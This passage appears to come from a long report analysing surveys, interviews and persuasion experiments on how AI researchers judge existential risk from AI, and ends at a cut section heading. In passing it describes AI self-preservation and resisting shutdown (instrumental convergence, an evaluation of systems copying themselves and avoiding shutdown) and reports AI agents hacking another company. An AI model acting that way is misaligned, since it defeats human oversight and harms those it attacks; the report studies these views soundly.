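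Researchers can also take AI risk seriously while thinking the public debate about it is poor. Fifty-five per cent told AI Impacts that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Since 58 per cent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance, some must hold both views. They may think the public is worried about the wrong risks or has bad reasons for its worries.

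### Question wording

Journalists often report AI Impacts' result as the chance that AI will kill everyone, but the direct question also covers permanent and severe disempowerment. AI Impacts concedes in its *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, that nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between extinction and disempowerment, and adds that researchers seem, anecdotally, to worry more about outcomes other than extinction. Someone who gave 5 per cent might have meant 1 per cent for extinction and 4 per cent for humanity surviving but disempowered.

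Of the respondents asked about extinction through loss of control of AI, 51 per cent gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, compared to 47 per cent of those asked about extinction from AI in general. These answers are inconsistent as a whole, because the general risk includes loss of control and so must be at least as likely. Different people answered each version, however, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. The gap may be chance, or naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. It looks larger in the medians (10 per cent against 5) because people answer in round numbers. When slightly under half of a group says 10 per cent or more, the median can be 5, and when slightly over half does, it is at least 10.

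The format of the question had a larger effect. Researchers gave extremely bad outcomes a mean of 9 per cent when they had to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes. The mean answer to the general version of the direct question was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Having to assign probability to four other outcomes leaves less for extinction. Both means are well above the median of 5 per cent because a minority gave very high numbers.

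Researchers' forecasts of AI progress depend even more on wording. They gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but the date they gave for a 50 per cent chance that machines could take over every occupation was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites this gap as a reason to be cautious about expert surveys in general.

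A 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues discuss, found a more extreme effect. College graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. If such examples affect AI researchers as strongly, their 5 per cent estimate might be almost meaningless. AI Impacts replies that someone whose real estimate is one in a million would probably type 0 or 1, and that many people in the survey gave answers well above 5 per cent, which are hard to read as mistaken attempts to express a tiny number. It adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and so have had more chances to compare it with other rare events, give similar or higher figures. These are good reasons to doubt that the effect is as large among researchers. AI Impacts could test this by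 showing the lightning example to half of its next sample.

Survey results also depend on what counts as "catastrophic". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. Assuming the world carries on as usual, they gave 18 of the risks a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. The examples of catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A single bad hurricane can cause losses that large, so the finding is less alarming than it seems beside AI Impacts' result. With pragmatic precautions, the number of risks above 10 per cent fell to five. These included dangerous capabilities and weapons, but also environmental harm and unemployment.

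### Coding the London answers

Respondents to the London survey answered in their own words, and the researchers interpreted the answers and sorted them into categories. One researcher drafted provisional categories from a tenth of the answers, and the team then discussed and refined them. The paper's account of its method gives no figure for how often two people would have put the same answer in the same category.

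Several categories are closely related to existential risk. The team filed "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" under existential risk, "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" under safety, and "eventual disempowerment of humans" under disempowerment. Adding alignment and control (4.0 per cent), advanced AI (2.0), safety (1.6) and disempowerment (1.0) to existential risk (3.4) gives 12 per cent. The true total is probably lower, because one answer could fall into several categories and some of these answers may have concerned minor failures. Still, a team with different interests could have reported that up to 12 per cent of researchers worry most about advanced AI escaping human control, slightly more than worry most about malicious use.

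The London team reports that nearly 25 per cent of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, which it groups as worries about what happens after AI leaves the laboratory. It gives no comparable total for worries about advanced AI. Some answers under malicious use may also belong with AI safety arguments, which include catastrophic misuse, because the category would cover fear of engineered viruses as well as fear of fraud. But the paper's example for this category is from a respondent who says they are not worried about "gone-rogue AI itself", only about what people do with much less intelligent systems. Even on the most generous count of AI safety worries, the greatest worry of most researchers is something else.

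### Non-response bias

Most people contacted for each survey did not respond, which causes non-response bias if their opinions differ from those of the people who did. Self-selection can have a strong effect. Before a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard, people who had chosen to attend were asked almost the same question that AI Impacts had asked researchers. Their median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, about ten times the researchers' median.

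AI Impacts tried to avoid or measure non-response bias in several ways. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It offered $50 to one small pilot group and nothing to another, found that the paid group responded much more often, and then offered the money to everyone. It also compared a sample of respondents with a sample of people who had not replied. People in industry were 61 per cent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 per cent as common. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely to respond as the people contacted in general.

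None of those comparisons measures opinions, which matter most. The best evidence about opinions comes from researchers with little prior interest in the subject. Only about 10 per cent of respondents had given a great deal of thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans, so AI safety specialists can't have made up much of the sample. AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had thought about the topic little or very little. They are unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about extinction, and their median was also 5 per cent.

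Surveys could overstate concern if worried researchers are more likely to respond. Suppose that 31 in every 100 researchers would give extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 per cent chance, and that they are twice as likely as the other 69 to complete a survey. They would then make up 62 of every 131 responses, or 47 per cent, which is what AI Impacts found on its general question. With the same bias, the 58 per cent who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance could come from a field in which only 41 per cent would do so. The claim that most researchers see at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe could therefore be wrong, but a large minority would probably still see that chance even if the bias were quite strong. Nobody has shown that worried researchers are twice as likely to respond, and the answers of those who had hardly thought about the subject suggest that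 they are not.

The bias could also go the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that expert surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. AI Impacts notes that people who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely than others to respond and gave a higher median answer to the extinction question (10 per cent), so a more balanced sample would have looked slightly more worried.

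The London team did not pay participants and does not describe any attempt to find out how people who ignored its emails differed from those who responded. Its reported response rate of 7.6 per cent counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Of those, 5,318 finished, and the team analysed the 4,260 who also had a recorded "yes" on the consent form, about 4 per cent of the 99,516 people invited. AI Impacts, which makes this criticism, reports a 15 per cent response rate for its own survey, counting everyone who answered at least one question and excluding addresses that didn't work. With all 20,066 addresses included, its rate is about 14 per cent, more than three times the London team's 4 per cent.

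A low response rate doesn't prove that a sample is biased, since the 96 per cent who didn't respond might have given the same answers as the 4 per cent who did. But the London team has less evidence than AI Impacts that its respondents are typical, and it accepts that people who respond to such surveys are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

### Funders and purposes

The London team's main complaint about AI Impacts is that its requests for probabilities treat researchers as though they had privileged access to the future, hide their uncertainty, and leave them no room to describe risk in other ways. The team also points out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both fund AI safety work, funded the AI Impacts survey.

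AI Impacts answers the charge that it fixed the result by saying that funding for such surveys is easy to find, so it has little reason to please any particular funder. It also says that, to reduce bias, it spent much of the money on paying respondents. In 2022 it tried invitations with different logos, including that of an institute known for warning about AI, and the response rates were similar. This is a reasonable defence against the charge, but a weaker one against a subtler influence. Funders who care about extinction can pay for surveys about it, and even if every survey is conducted honestly, those surveys then produce most of the numbers that journalists quote.

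The London team also favours a particular view of AI. It cites Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as normal technology" approvingly and interprets its results as evidence that researchers share that view. But someone who worries most about misinformation can also expect superintelligence in ten years. In the same survey, 51 per cent of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, which makes it hard to say that most of them see AI as just another technology, although the team let them decide what AGI means. Each group asked the question that would make its own view of AI look most typical of researchers.

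Much of the dispute is about whether researchers can forecast the future, and AI Impacts largely concedes that they can't do so reliably. It defends its survey more modestly, as a response to people who used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. Sincere answers can refute that claim even if the forecasts are inaccurate. Explaining who adopts AI safety arguments also requires only that respondents answer sincerely, so AI Impacts' survey is more useful for that purpose than its critics allow.

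### Industry, academia and belief in AGI

In AI Impacts' survey, researchers in industry and academia both gave extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 5 per cent. If salaries shaped opinions about catastrophe, the industry figure should be lower. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about the benefits, giving extremely good outcomes a median probability of about 13 per cent, compared with 10 per cent among academics. The London team lists differences between the two sectors over hype, jobs and the environment, but doesn't compare their views on existential risk.

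This is weak evidence against the material-interest explanation, because "industry" covers everyone from a bank's data scientist to an OpenAI employee with valuable shares. People in industry were also less likely to answer AI Impacts' invitation, and the leading laboratories publish less and less at the conferences it uses to find participants. Both surveys therefore probably have the least reach among the people with the most money at stake.

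Seniority did not matter much either. Among authors with more than 1,000 citations, 59 per cent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance, almost the same as in the whole sample. The figure was 48 per cent among people who had spent at least twenty years in their field. This second group may have learned scepticism from earlier periods of hype, or may belong to a generation with different training.

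Researchers who had thought a lot about the topic gave a median 9 per cent chance of extinction or disempowerment, against 5 per cent among those who had thought about it little. This fits the exposure explanation, but Grace and colleagues acknowledge that worried people may think about the subject more. A table in their appendix suggests a much wider gap: 71 per cent of those who had thought a lot put the chance of extremely bad outcomes above 10 per cent, against 34 per cent of those who had thought little. Another table there gives both groups a median of 5 per cent on that question, so one of the two tables must be wrong.

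Researchers' worries about AI differ more clearly by whether they believe in AGI than by where they work. In the London survey, those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment more often than the others did, and hype less often. Part of the difference over existential risk may arise because the survey asked for only one worry, so people who rarely named hype had to name something else. That might also explain why believers in AGI were 3 percentage points more likely to name privacy, which has no obvious connection with AGI. Asking people to rate every worry separately would show whether believers are more afraid of catastrophe or just less bothered by hype.

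Researchers can think AGI is inevitable without expecting current methods to produce it. In a smaller survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. A researcher who believes AGI will require ideas nobody has had yet has little reason to worry about the systems companies are building today.

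### Researchers and the British public

The London team took some of its questions from a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. Researchers and the public differed most on AI's benefits. Eighty-seven per cent of researchers thought that the benefits outweigh or balance the risks, compared with 57 per cent of the public. Fewer than 1 per cent of researchers, but 36 per cent of the public, said that AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives.

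Researchers and the public agreed much more about harms. When they chose from a list, both groups most often selected disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth most common choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was reduced social interaction. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later, although the team found no substantial differences when it checked the British researchers separately. The similarity also depends on the list, which came from a survey about everyday life and so can't show whether researchers and the public agree about catastrophe.

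Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard (2025) also compared AI scientists with the public, using responses from 2,352 scientists and a public survey. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the study grouped respondents statistically by their pattern of answers. The largest group of scientists, 41 per cent, was "ambivalent", seeing both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 per cent of the public. Another 21 per cent of scientists were positive, compared with 4 per cent of the public, while sceptics made up 10 per cent of scientists and 25 per cent of the public. A Pew Research Center survey likewise found American experts more optimistic than the public, though both wanted more regulation.

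The ambivalent group is consistent with the optimists in AI Impacts' survey who gave extinction a small chance. It also counts against dividing researchers into those who fear AI and those who are enthusiastic about it. Many researchers seem to be both, and newspaper reports present them as one or the other depending on which question they answered.

### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, which organises forecasting tournaments, questions the same people repeatedly so that it can eventually check their answers. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have an unusually good record of prediction. In spring 2026 the institute asked the panel when an AI model would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update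 Their AI Timelines* gives median dates of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

Superforecasters expect rapid progress but have been much less worried about extinction than AI experts. In the 2022 tournament that Karger and colleagues ran, superforecasters gave AI a median chance of 0.38 per cent of causing human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3 per cent. The superforecasters who predicted rapid progress were different people answering at a different time, so the comparison is loose. But it suggests that people who dismiss the risk need not think that AI is progressing slowly. They may doubt a later step in the argument, such as the claim that a very capable system would try to take control or would be able to.

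In late spring 2026 the institute also asked its panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed at least 10 per cent of the world's population, according to *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. The question leaves out disempowerment and specifies a death toll, so its answers are not comparable with AI Impacts' medians. The article concludes that AI will probably not kill everyone but that the odds remain worryingly high.

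The panel has had problems with wording as well. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of their fellow panellists would eventually say that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress, and the average answer for 2030 was 23 per cent. The institute first reported this as a probability, then changed the text after criticism, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. A predicted share is different from a probability. If every expert were sure that exactly 23 per cent of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, they would all give it no chance of winning a majority.

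### Changes since 2016

AI Impacts has asked researchers about the chance of extremely bad outcomes since 2016, when AI systems could do far less. The median answer was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between the last two surveys, the mean fell from 14 to 9 per cent, and the share giving at least 10 per cent fell from 48 to 38 per cent. ChatGPT and the two open letters about AI risk appeared in that period, and researchers' estimate of when machines could do every task moved 13 years earlier. If visible progress or exposure to the arguments simply made people more worried, their estimates of the risk should have risen. The comparison calls for caution, partly because only 559 people answered this question in 2022, compared with 2,704 in 2023.

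The share of respondents who wanted society to give safety research more priority grew from 49 per cent in 2016 to 68 per cent in 2022 and 70 per cent in 2023. Most of the increase therefore came before ChatGPT made AI risk a popular subject. The question defines safety research broadly, as any work that mainly aims to minimise AI's risks, so someone who cares only about unreliable medical software could also support giving it more priority.

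AI Impacts carried out its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives details. The median probability for extinction or disempowerment doubled to 10 per cent, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. Across all three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent, compared with about 47 per cent in 2023 when that year's versions are combined in proportion to their respondents. Because 5 and 10 per cent are both popular answers, this shift of four or five points was enough to move the median from one to the other.

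Even that shift may not reflect a change of mind, because the response rate fell from 15 to 10 per cent and the 2024 respondents could have been a more concerned selection of researchers. Respondents also gave an earlier date for a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task, 2042 rather than 2047. Anyone who thinks the danger comes from such machines might reasonably worry more as a result, but the two surveys do not show whether the same people changed both answers.

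All of these surveys, including the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, came too early to measure any response to the most alarming events of 2026. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) recounts that about 700 AI agents at OpenAI hacked into another company that summer, and that a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that the leading firms were racing to build systems they could not control.

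Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, AI Impacts had asked researchers what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five per cent chose a slower rate than the current one, and 39 per cent chose a faster one. The surveys asked different questions, so even if the two groups were comparable, the large gap between the results might not reflect a change of opinion. A researcher might feel most optimistic at the current speed and still support a pause after seeing what happened that summer.

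## Interviews and persuasion experiments

Surveys record what researchers think, but they don't show whether the people who dismiss AI safety arguments have ever considered them. If those people dismiss the arguments out of ignorance, hearing them explained should change their minds. Researchers have tried explaining the arguments through interviews, assigned readings, a public talk, an opinion poll and an eight-week debate.

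### Objections raised in interviews

In February and March 2022, several months before ChatGPT appeared, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, 92 of them were chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences, and the other five were recommended. The invitation asked about the benefits and risks of AI without mentioning AI safety, so it should not have attracted people because they already cared about the subject. But Gates says that few people replied and that those who did were friendlier than average. Friendly people may be more willing to agree with an interviewer.

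The interviewees heard two arguments. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was a version of instrumental convergence, that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. The interviewees were divided on both. Some expected developers to solve these problems as part of their normal work, or to catch them in testing before release. Others pointed out that humans also have conflicting goals, and that the world survives this. The most common replies to the second argument were that designers would not give a system an objective that created this incentive, and that humans or other AI systems would supervise it. Seventeen interviewees said they worried more about misuse, and eleven thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous.

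In most of these objections, the researchers predict that engineers will find and fix the problem. Researchers who have spent years debugging software have good reason to expect this, unless the system is deceptively aligned. Professional training explains the objections better than ignorance does, since the researchers had just heard the arguments and were judging them by their own experience.

Interviewees who accepted either argument usually also expected AGI to arrive eventually, but many who expected AGI rejected the arguments. Some interviewees had no settled opinion about AGI. Of the 30 who said at some point that it would never happen, nine also estimated when it might arrive.

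Five or six months later, 51 per cent of interviewees said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This is surprisingly high for an hour's talk with a stranger, but it could include researchers who came away thinking the arguments about extinction were weaker than they had supposed. There was also no comparison group who had spent an hour discussing something else. The 15 per cent who said they had done something new at work as a result are a more useful figure, because acting on an argument usually takes more effort than agreeing with it, though this figure still relies on their own account of what they did and why.

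### Tools and agents

Field (2025) based the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* on these interviews. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field used a language model to extract the objections from 42 transcripts, then reworded the nine most common as statements for people to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey went to 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10 per cent) responded. Most of the safety researchers among them came from the Cambridge AI safety fellowship that funded the study.

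The average answers to eight of the statements were as follows.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
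| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Two of these groups are tiny. Field's percentages for each occupation, applied to all 111 respondents, give about 10 safety researchers and 18 people in industry, but the averages suggest the groups were even smaller. Seven whole-number answers can average 1.57 if they add up to 11, but ten cannot. The safety researchers' averages all fit a group of seven, and the industry averages all fit a group of 14. In a group of seven, one person switching from 1 to 5 would raise the average by 0.57.

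One unusual person could not account for the gap between safety researchers and everyone else on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, but the gap may reflect one fellowship more than safety researchers in general. Academics and people in industry differed by only 0.30 on that question, which could easily be chance. The difference is in the direction that the material-interest explanation predicts, but people in industry were also the least likely to say that safety work wastes time, the opposite of what one would expect from employees worried about extra costs.

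Field concludes that experts hold one of two worldviews, seeing AI either as a "controllable tool" or as an "uncontrollable agent". Respondents who thought the risks were overstated tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own and that people can always switch them off. They also tended to want AGI sooner. Those who expected AIs to develop self-preservation drives tended to want technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophe. Average agreement that we can always turn AIs off was 3.4 among people who wanted AGI "soon" and 1.8 among those who wanted nobody ever to build it.

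These clusters are groups of statements, so the respondents don't necessarily divide into two camps. Forty-three per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20 per cent must have agreed with both. AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers found a similar overlap.

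The table also shows that safety researchers were only slightly more likely than academics to expect self-preservation drives (averages of 3.71 and 3.35). They differed far more over whether people could simply turn off a badly behaved system (1.29 and 2.93). As in the interviews, much of the dispute is about what humans will be able to do if a system tries to preserve itself.

### Familiarity and concern

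Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Respondents who knew the term "instrumental convergence" better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which means that familiarity with the term accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. The link looks stronger in another comparison. Of the people who knew at least a fair amount about "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that outperform humans), 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

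Respondents knew more about instrumental convergence than Field's summary implies. Field writes that only 21 per cent had heard of it, but this is the share who said they knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. In the survey's table, 63 per cent had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, so at least 37 per cent knew a little or more. People can also be unfamiliar with terms from their own field, as 43 per cent had never heard of empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine-learning theory, or had only heard of it. And people can believe in instrumental convergence without knowing its name. Fifty-one per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in advanced AIs, more than twice the share who knew the term fairly well.

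Even a strong correlation between familiarity with AI safety arguments and worry about AI could arise because worried people read more, or because joining a community increases both. Someone who joins a safety fellowship was probably concerned before she applied, and once there she learns the vocabulary from colleagues and makes friends who share her concern.

The few safety researchers in the sample could account for most of the correlation. If they all knew the term "instrumental convergence" well, and if among everyone else knowing it were unrelated to thinking the risks overstated, the correlation across the whole sample would still be about −0.2, given averages and variation like those in the survey. Recalculating it for academics alone would show whether any relationship remains.

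### Readings assigned at random

To test whether reading the arguments changes minds, Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four passages. Three contained warnings, written by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook; Bill Joy, a computer scientist whose well-known warning deals mostly with other technologies; and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who gave a vivid account of the near future. The fourth, a *WIRED* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk and served as the baseline. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading.

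Participants became very slightly more concerned, but the change was not statistically significant, and the four passages had similar effects. Field takes this as support for the idea that experts have robust worldviews that resist persuasion, but the experiment was too small to show that. Only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 for each passage. With groups of that size, a rough calculation suggests that the smallest difference Field could reliably have detected was between half a point and one point on the five-point scale. The experiment would probably have missed an effect half that size, which would still be important if it happened to every AI researcher.

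Some respondents' comments are more informative than the averages. One complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected that anyone with scientific training knows not to extrapolate from a graph. Both rejected the kind of reasoning used in the safety argument they had read, so more of the same literature would be unlikely to persuade them. Respondents found Russell's passage the most convincing, perhaps because he is a prominent AI researcher himself, but the passages differed in too many ways for the survey to show why.

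### Newcomers and experts at a talk

An event at Harvard in March 2026 produced a clearer change. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Soares and Kestin report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of the roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed surveys before and after the event. Twenty-nine raised their estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, six lowered it, and 54 did not change it. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

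| How much respondents had heard before | Number | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The exposure explanation predicts some of this. People who have already heard an argument have less reason to change their minds when they hear it again, so newcomers should move most. But the explanation also predicts that the people who had heard most would arrive with the highest estimates of risk. Instead, familiarity had no significant relationship with perceived risk before the talk, and afterwards people with more prior knowledge gave lower estimates on average. One possible reason is that newcomers who were already alarmed were more likely to attend a talk with that title than those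 who thought the idea silly.

The drop among self-described experts is two people out of ten, so it could easily be chance. The rise among newcomers is harder to dismiss, but nobody surveyed a comparison group who had attended a different talk. The audience answered the second survey immediately after Soares's talk, and some may have given the answer they thought was expected. Asking them again six months later would have shown how much of the change lasted.

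### Ten arguments and one about music

AI Impacts tested more arguments on more people, though its participants were members of the American public rather than experts. Its *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024) sets out ten arguments, with counterarguments to each. One is that humans will build highly competent agents without working out how to give them goals compatible with human welfare, and that those agents will end up controlling the future. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), about 570 people, 500 of them in the main poll, each estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of the arguments, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the probability again.

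In the first, much smaller poll, 21 people lowered their estimates after reading an argument for AI risk and only seven raised them. AI Impacts thinks this was because it had printed the counterarguments underneath. It removed them for the main poll, in which 20 per cent of participants raised their estimates, 15 per cent lowered them and 65 per cent did not change them. Among 500 people, that is roughly 100 increases and 75 decreases. If people who changed their estimates were equally likely to raise or lower them, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in fifteen. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

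One group read a control argument, which AI Impacts introduced, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but which said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. It did poorly at raising estimates of the risk, which is reassuring, but two of the ten real arguments did worse. People who call an argument compelling may therefore mean little more than that it was clear or polite. Neither Gates's interviews nor the Harvard survey had a control of this kind, so some of the persuasion they recorded may also reflect little more than that.

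The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates of the chance of extinction. It gave 5 per cent as an example of an expert estimate, but the median participant had started at 11 per cent. As one reader of the results pointed out, this would give such a person a reason to worry less. The arguments that raised estimates most were about human processes getting out of hand, such as people using catastrophic tools. Arguments about a new species of artificial agent raised them less. Only about 45 people read each argument, so the order might change if AI Impacts ran the poll again.

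### The forecasters' debate

All of these experiments gave people an hour or less with the arguments, and a sceptic could need much longer. When experts and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament failed to agree about extinction, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments before, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them.

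The institute tested this in April and May 2023, in an experiment described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). It recruited 11 "concerned" participants, all specialists in AI safety or related research, and 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended or approved the concerned group. Over eight weeks, the participants read, argued on an online forum and held moderated video calls in pairs, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

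Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Little of this movement came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates for substantive reasons and four lowered them.

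The participants could summarise the other side's best arguments well. The sceptics described instrumental convergence, the difficulty of alignment and the pressure on developers to cut corners. The concerned participants described the many steps that extinction would require and the lack of direct evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement, although some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

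This is strong evidence that informed people can continue to dismiss the arguments. It is weaker evidence about how people respond when they first hear them, because the institute chose sceptics who had taken part in the 2022 tournament and had still given AI less than a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction. That excluded anyone whom the arguments had persuaded in 2022. The concerned participants had already worked on AI risk and presumably knew many of the objections. Gates's interviewees and the Harvard newcomers were closer to a first encounter, and more of them reported a change. So exposure may explain why some people become concerned but do little to explain why committed sceptics remain sceptical.

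The two groups agreed more than one would guess from their headline numbers. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that, by 2100, AI would outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant areas of mental work. The sceptics put the chance of a severe outcome within the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40 per cent. Such outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. The groups differed mainly over timing. The median date at which participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

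Different starting assumptions lay behind the disagreement. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both sides relied on comparisons with the past, and neither could prove in the debate that its comparison was the right one.

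The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25 to about 23 per cent if evaluators did not find this. The median sceptic would raise theirs from 0.1 to 1 per cent if evaluators did, but thought that only 1 per cent likely. In expectation, learning the answer would close about 5 per cent of the gap between a typical pair of concerned and sceptical participants.

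Part of the reason is arithmetic. Someone whose estimate is 0.1 per cent cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later raising it to 1 per cent, because a tenth of 1 per cent is already 0.1 per cent. If she thinks the chance is higher, she ought to raise her estimate now. Sceptics may therefore be willing to raise their estimates in response to evidence and still expect that they will never have to.

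New evidence might not reduce the disagreement between the groups. Ten of the 22 participants said that global economic growth above 15 per cent in a single year before 2070 would make them more worried about catastrophe, eight said it would make them less worried, and four said it would do neither. Some thought such growth would show that people had learned to control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was near.

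Other fields have had similar trouble. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 per cent of scholars who had worked on joint studies with their intellectual opponents described some change of belief, 24 per cent described none, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

Participants in the AI debate also disagreed about whose change of mind should count. One question was whether, by 2030, at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. A concerned participant whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Riley would go from 30 per cent to 15 if they did, and to about 34 if they did not. A sceptic called Claire, who put the risk at one in a billion, would not change her estimate either way, and seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question said the same. Each group found it highly informative whether its own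 peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect those they trust to have good reasons, but could not rule out that people simply wish to agree with their friends. In either case, an argument for AI risk may have little effect on a sceptic until it comes from someone she already trusts.

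## Publication networks in AI safety and AI ethics

If people mostly accept arguments from colleagues they trust, an argument should spread among academics along their working relationships. Published papers record many of these relationships. In a co-authorship network, each researcher is a point, and a line joins any two who have written a paper together. Text analysis identifies what the papers are about, usually by counting or comparing words in their titles and abstracts. An ideal study would combine both methods over time to check whether researchers begin to write about a topic such as instrumental convergence after a co-author has. The main studies of AI safety and AI ethics instead pool several years of papers, so they can measure how separate the two communities are but not how arguments move between them.

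### Labelling the papers

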